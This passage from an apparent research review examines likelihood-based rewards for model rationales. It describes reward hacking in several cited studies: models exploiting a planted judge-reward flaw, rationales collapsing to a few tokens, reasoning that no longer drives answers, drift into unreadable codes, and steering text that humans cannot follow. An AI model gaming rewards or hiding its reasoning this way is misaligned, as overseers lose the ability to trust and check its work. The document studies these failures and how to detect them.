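Agreement recovers at the end because both rationales in nearly every pair have the same fault. A researcher who checked only at the start and the end would conclude that nothing had changed. Judges would have to compare late rationales with early ones to notice the fault.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, report a case in which a likelihood score rose while quality fell. They rewarded a model for writing responses to which a frozen copy of the starting model assigned high probability. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, equivalent to a typical token probability rising from 22 to 51 per cent. A model judge's rating of the responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10 as they became longer and more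 repetitive. This result shows that freezing the scoring model is not enough to prevent the problem. The same may not happen with rationales, because the score used here measures how predictable a response is, not how well a rationale predicts an answer.

Their remedy is to limit the reward for likelihood. A response gets a small bonus if its likelihood lies between those of two responses from the starting model, and no reward at all if its likelihood exceeds both. Jiang and colleagues limit the reward differently in *OPERA*. They count the reasoning steps that make the reference response more probable, ignore the size of each gain, and give progressively less credit for each additional step.

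Text can also influence a model in ways that people can't follow. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce paragraphs that steer a model towards a chosen answer. Annotators read these paragraphs alongside 50 multiple-choice questions and picked the option that each text supported most. They identified the intended answer for only 4 per cent of the paragraphs, compared with 86 per cent for paraphrases, yet they considered only 8 per cent of the paragraphs irrelevant or incoherent. These paragraphs are an extreme case because they were written solely to steer the model, but similar text could get a high likelihood score even if a person saw no support for the answer in it.

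A check made early in training can miss problems that appear later. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a flaw to a reward based on a model judge's scores by giving responses a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the flaw, and the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between training steps 68 and 478. A check at step 60 would have missed all six cases, and one at step 100 would have missed four.

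The flaws that took longest to appear were generally those least common among successful responses early in training. This pattern is tentative because there are only six cases, but it suggests that a feature is easier to exploit if it isn't initially associated with bad work. A human check before training is also less likely to reveal such a feature.

### Repeating the comparison during training

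The direct test is to repeat the blind comparison, for example before training, halfway through and at the end. The current model should write new pairs each time, because old pairs only test the score on rationales from an earlier model. Some questions should come from the training data, where selection takes place, and others from a test set.

The same fixed scoring model should score all the pairs. Piao and Park use the model in training to score its own reasoning, so the scoring model changes along with the text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues show why this matters. When a model trains on its own log-probability score, each update follows the average of

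log p(answer | question, rationale) × ∇ log p(rationale | question) + ∇ log p(answer | question, rationale)

where ∇ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The part before the plus sign makes high-scoring rationales more likely. The part after it makes the reference answer more likely after whatever rationale the model has written, so the score can rise even if the rationales don't change. A fixed scoring model removes this effect. If training uses the changing score, though, the researcher should record that as well, because it is the one that decides which rationales the model learns from.

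It is best to save the rationales from each stage and mix them in the same judging sessions. Otherwise, agreement could seem to change because judges become stricter or more tired over time. Detecting a fall in agreement from 80 to 70 per cent takes about 294 decided pairs per stage. With three stages and COALITION's rate of ties, judges would have to read about 1,400 pairs. Asking them to compare early rationales with late ones takes only about 30 decided pairs if the difference is large enough that they prefer one stage's rationales 80 per cent of the time.

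COALITION ran its human test only once. The annotators read rationales for test questions, and the fully trained variants presumably wrote them, since the trained controller was already in use. Selection had happened earlier, in two rounds on training questions. The first-round rationales came from variants that had not yet trained on any preferences, and the second-round rationales came from variants that had already trained on rationales for the same questions. The 81 per cent agreement rate may therefore not apply to either round.

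The rationales seem to have changed between rounds. The number of newly written pairs used for training rose on every dataset, by 5 to 20 per cent (on GSM8K, from 1,317 to 1,489). If the filter explains this, more of the winners in round two made the reference answer more probable than it was without a rationale. Patnaik and colleagues don't report whether people's agreement with the score also changed.

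Two studies come close to the missing test. In Wang and colleagues' study, two authors scored responses from 24 training steps, and the automatic scores differed from the human ones by 0.095 on average, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two authors scored responses individually rather than in pairs, and the reward was not a likelihood. Wang and colleagues also consider frequent human feedback throughout training infeasible. Gurung and Lapata trained on a likelihood score, but their comparison of plans from before and after training was inconclusive, and their annotators judged only the resulting chapters, not the plans.

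### What COALITION's ablation shows

A score can be useful for training even if people often disagree with it. Patnaik and colleagues tested this in an ablation where the small fine-tuned model rated the rationales, replacing selection by likelihood. They ran both versions with and without COALITION's training filter. The table shows how often Llama3-8B answered correctly with the resulting rationales.

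| Selection method | Filter | GSM8K | WinoGrande | PIQA | HellaSwag | CSQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | Yes | 81.06 | 77.13 | 83.26 | 63.23 | 82.06 |
| Model's ratings | Yes | 78.24 | 75.69 | 80.14 | 60.21 | 77.49 |
| Likelihood | No | 75.46 | 72.28 | 76.92 | 58.55 | 77.43 |
| Model's ratings | No | 73.19 | 71.37 | 76.16 | 56.92 | 77.01 |
| No rationale | – | 75.89 | 71.98 | 78.51 | 57.69 | 76.17 |

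Likelihood selection was better on all five datasets, by an average of 3.0 points with the filter and 1.2 without it. The WinoGrande differences are small enough to be chance, and the researchers don't report how much results vary between training runs, but likelihood selection did better in all ten comparisons.

Without the filter, however, likelihood selection averaged 72.1 per cent accuracy, the same as with no rationale at all. The filter also uses the likelihood score, so the version that combines the filter with the model's ratings still partly depends on likelihood. The ablation therefore probably understates how much the score contributes to COALITION as a whole, but it shows that picking the better of two rationales is only part of that contribution.

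These results are good evidence that the score is a useful training signal, but they don't show that people would find the rationales better to read. One version of Llama3-8B scored the rationales during training, and another used them in the test. A rationale that skips a step the model can fill in might work for both and still confuse a person. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to compare final rationales from the two versions of the system, which Patnaik and colleagues don't report doing.

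The usefulness does extend to other tasks. When the researchers trained six models on general questions instead of the target datasets, accuracy rose on all ten benchmarks for every model, but people didn't judge those rationales either.

### Short answers and long answers

Using probability or log-probability as the reward makes little difference to accuracy on short answers, but the choice can be decisive for long ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters, using different rewards. The short-answer questions came from two mathematics collections, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). For long answers, they used NuminaProof, a set of about 50,000 proofs, and about 50,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Each model scored its own rationales during training.

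The table shows the results for Llama on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most probable token, and "sampled" means it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity of the reference answer | Rationale length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
| Correct or incorrect | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
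| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |

All three rewards led to similar greedy accuracy. The log-probability reward led to lower accuracy with sampling but by far the lowest perplexity, because it heavily penalises a model for assigning almost no probability to the right answer. The model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers, so sampling picks a wrong one more often. Rationale length dipped early in training under this reward, then recovered.

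On long answers, the rationales almost disappeared.

| Model and data | Perplexity before | Probability reward | Log-probability reward | Length before | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 474 | 470 | 9 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 226 | 225 | 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 134 | 59 | 14 |
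| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 | 17 |

The lengths include formatting tokens, and a response with no rationale counts as 5, so a length of 9 means there is almost no rationale. The log-probability reward made the reference answers more likely, but only as much as ordinary fine-tuning without rationales, which reached the same perplexity to two decimal places in all four cases. The probability reward mostly failed because an exact match with a long answer is very unlikely. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, which leaves almost no reward to learn from.

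Probability and log-probability always pick the same rationale, but after training on proofs, Llama wrote 470-token rationales with one and 9-token rationales with the other. A human check before training could not have predicted this difference, because the picks were identical. After training, judges have little to compare if the rationales are nearly empty.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain the collapse. They found that the starting models gave the correct answer a higher log-probability after shorter rationales, so training initially favoured shorter rationales. Penalties for short rationales, or for moving too far from the starting model, kept the rationales longer but made the reference answers less likely. In another experiment, they first taught Llama to predict the reference proofs after its own rationales. The rationales then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but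 the perplexity only matched that of fine-tuning without rationales. They note that an earlier study eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers with roughly ten times as much training, so the collapse may not be inevitable.

Comparing each score with the score for no rationale might help. Gurung and Lapata, who reward a plan's improvement over no plan, propose setting negative improvements to zero. A harmful plan then gets the same reward as an empty one, which removes the incentive to write less when every plan is harmful. COALITION's filter should have a similar effect, because it discards pairs in which both rationales are harmful. Nobody seems to have tested whether either measure would have prevented the collapse in these experiments.

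### When rationales stop mattering to the answer

Even rationales of normal length may have little to do with a model's answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers, and measured the reasoning in two ways.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the text off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of the answer it gave after the full text. Then they calculate

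CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the answer's probability after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, CIR is zero, because the rest of the reasoning changed nothing. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms).

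Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer with and without the question (the test described earlier).

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The researchers also trained copies of the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, these copies scored about 5 points higher on average than the reasoning models. On the other tasks, the reasoning models scored about 18 points higher.

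These experiments rewarded correct answers, not likelihood, but the two are closely related. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the probability of the reference answer is the average reward a model would get if it earned 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Training on probability could therefore have the same weakness. If the reasoning no longer affects a model's answer, two rationales for the same question will get nearly identical likelihood scores. Their order will be mostly noise, and agreement with people will approach 50 per cent.

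Two changes to training can improve the reasoning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model on 64 examples of good reasoning per task before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and SR was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, with little or no loss of accuracy.

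The language of the rationales can change too. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding only the probability of a correct answer puts no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language. The reward depends on the answer, so a model can keep it just as high while writing its reasoning in any code it can use. The proof shows that unlimited drift is possible, not that it will happen. Ordinary fine-tuning on example texts limits drift because the model has to keep imitating the examples.

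Training only for correct answers may make reasoning just slightly harder to read. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), it lowered an automatic readability rating, given by a model, from about 93 to 91. Human judges might see a larger or smaller drop.

### Other wordings and other scoring models

Yang and colleagues note that open-ended tasks can have several valid outcomes. The likelihood score, however, rewards a rationale for predicting one particular text, including its style. Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens, five of which carry the key facts. Rationale A explains the facts and raises the log-probability of each of those five tokens by 0.8, for a total gain of 4. Rationale B misses the facts but imitates the reference's style, which raises the log-probability of each of the other 95 tokens by 0.05, for a total gain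 of 4.75. Likelihood-based selection would pick B, although most judges would prefer A.

A researcher can detect this by writing a second reference answer with the same content in different words and scoring the pairs again. If the winner changes in 12 per cent of the decided pairs, the agreement rate can differ by at most 12 points between the two references, because the judges' choices stay the same. If many winners change, the score depends heavily on the reference's wording. Pairs whose winner changes are also poor training data, and the researcher could leave them out or treat them as ties.

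The same method works for a new scoring model. If two scoring models pick the same rationale in 90 per cent of decided pairs, and people agree with one model in 81 per cent of those pairs, then people agree with the other in between 71 and 91 per cent. With the original judgements, a researcher can calculate the exact rate without asking anyone to read the pairs again.

COALITION improved accuracy with six models from four families, but each system used its own model to score the rationales, and the human test covered only one unnamed model. Scoring models may become less interchangeable as training continues. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs developed different ways of writing, even with the same starting model and data, so a scoring model that works well on one run's rationales may do worse on another's. The researcher needs people to judge new pairs from the new run,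 because rescoring old pairs won't reveal this problem.
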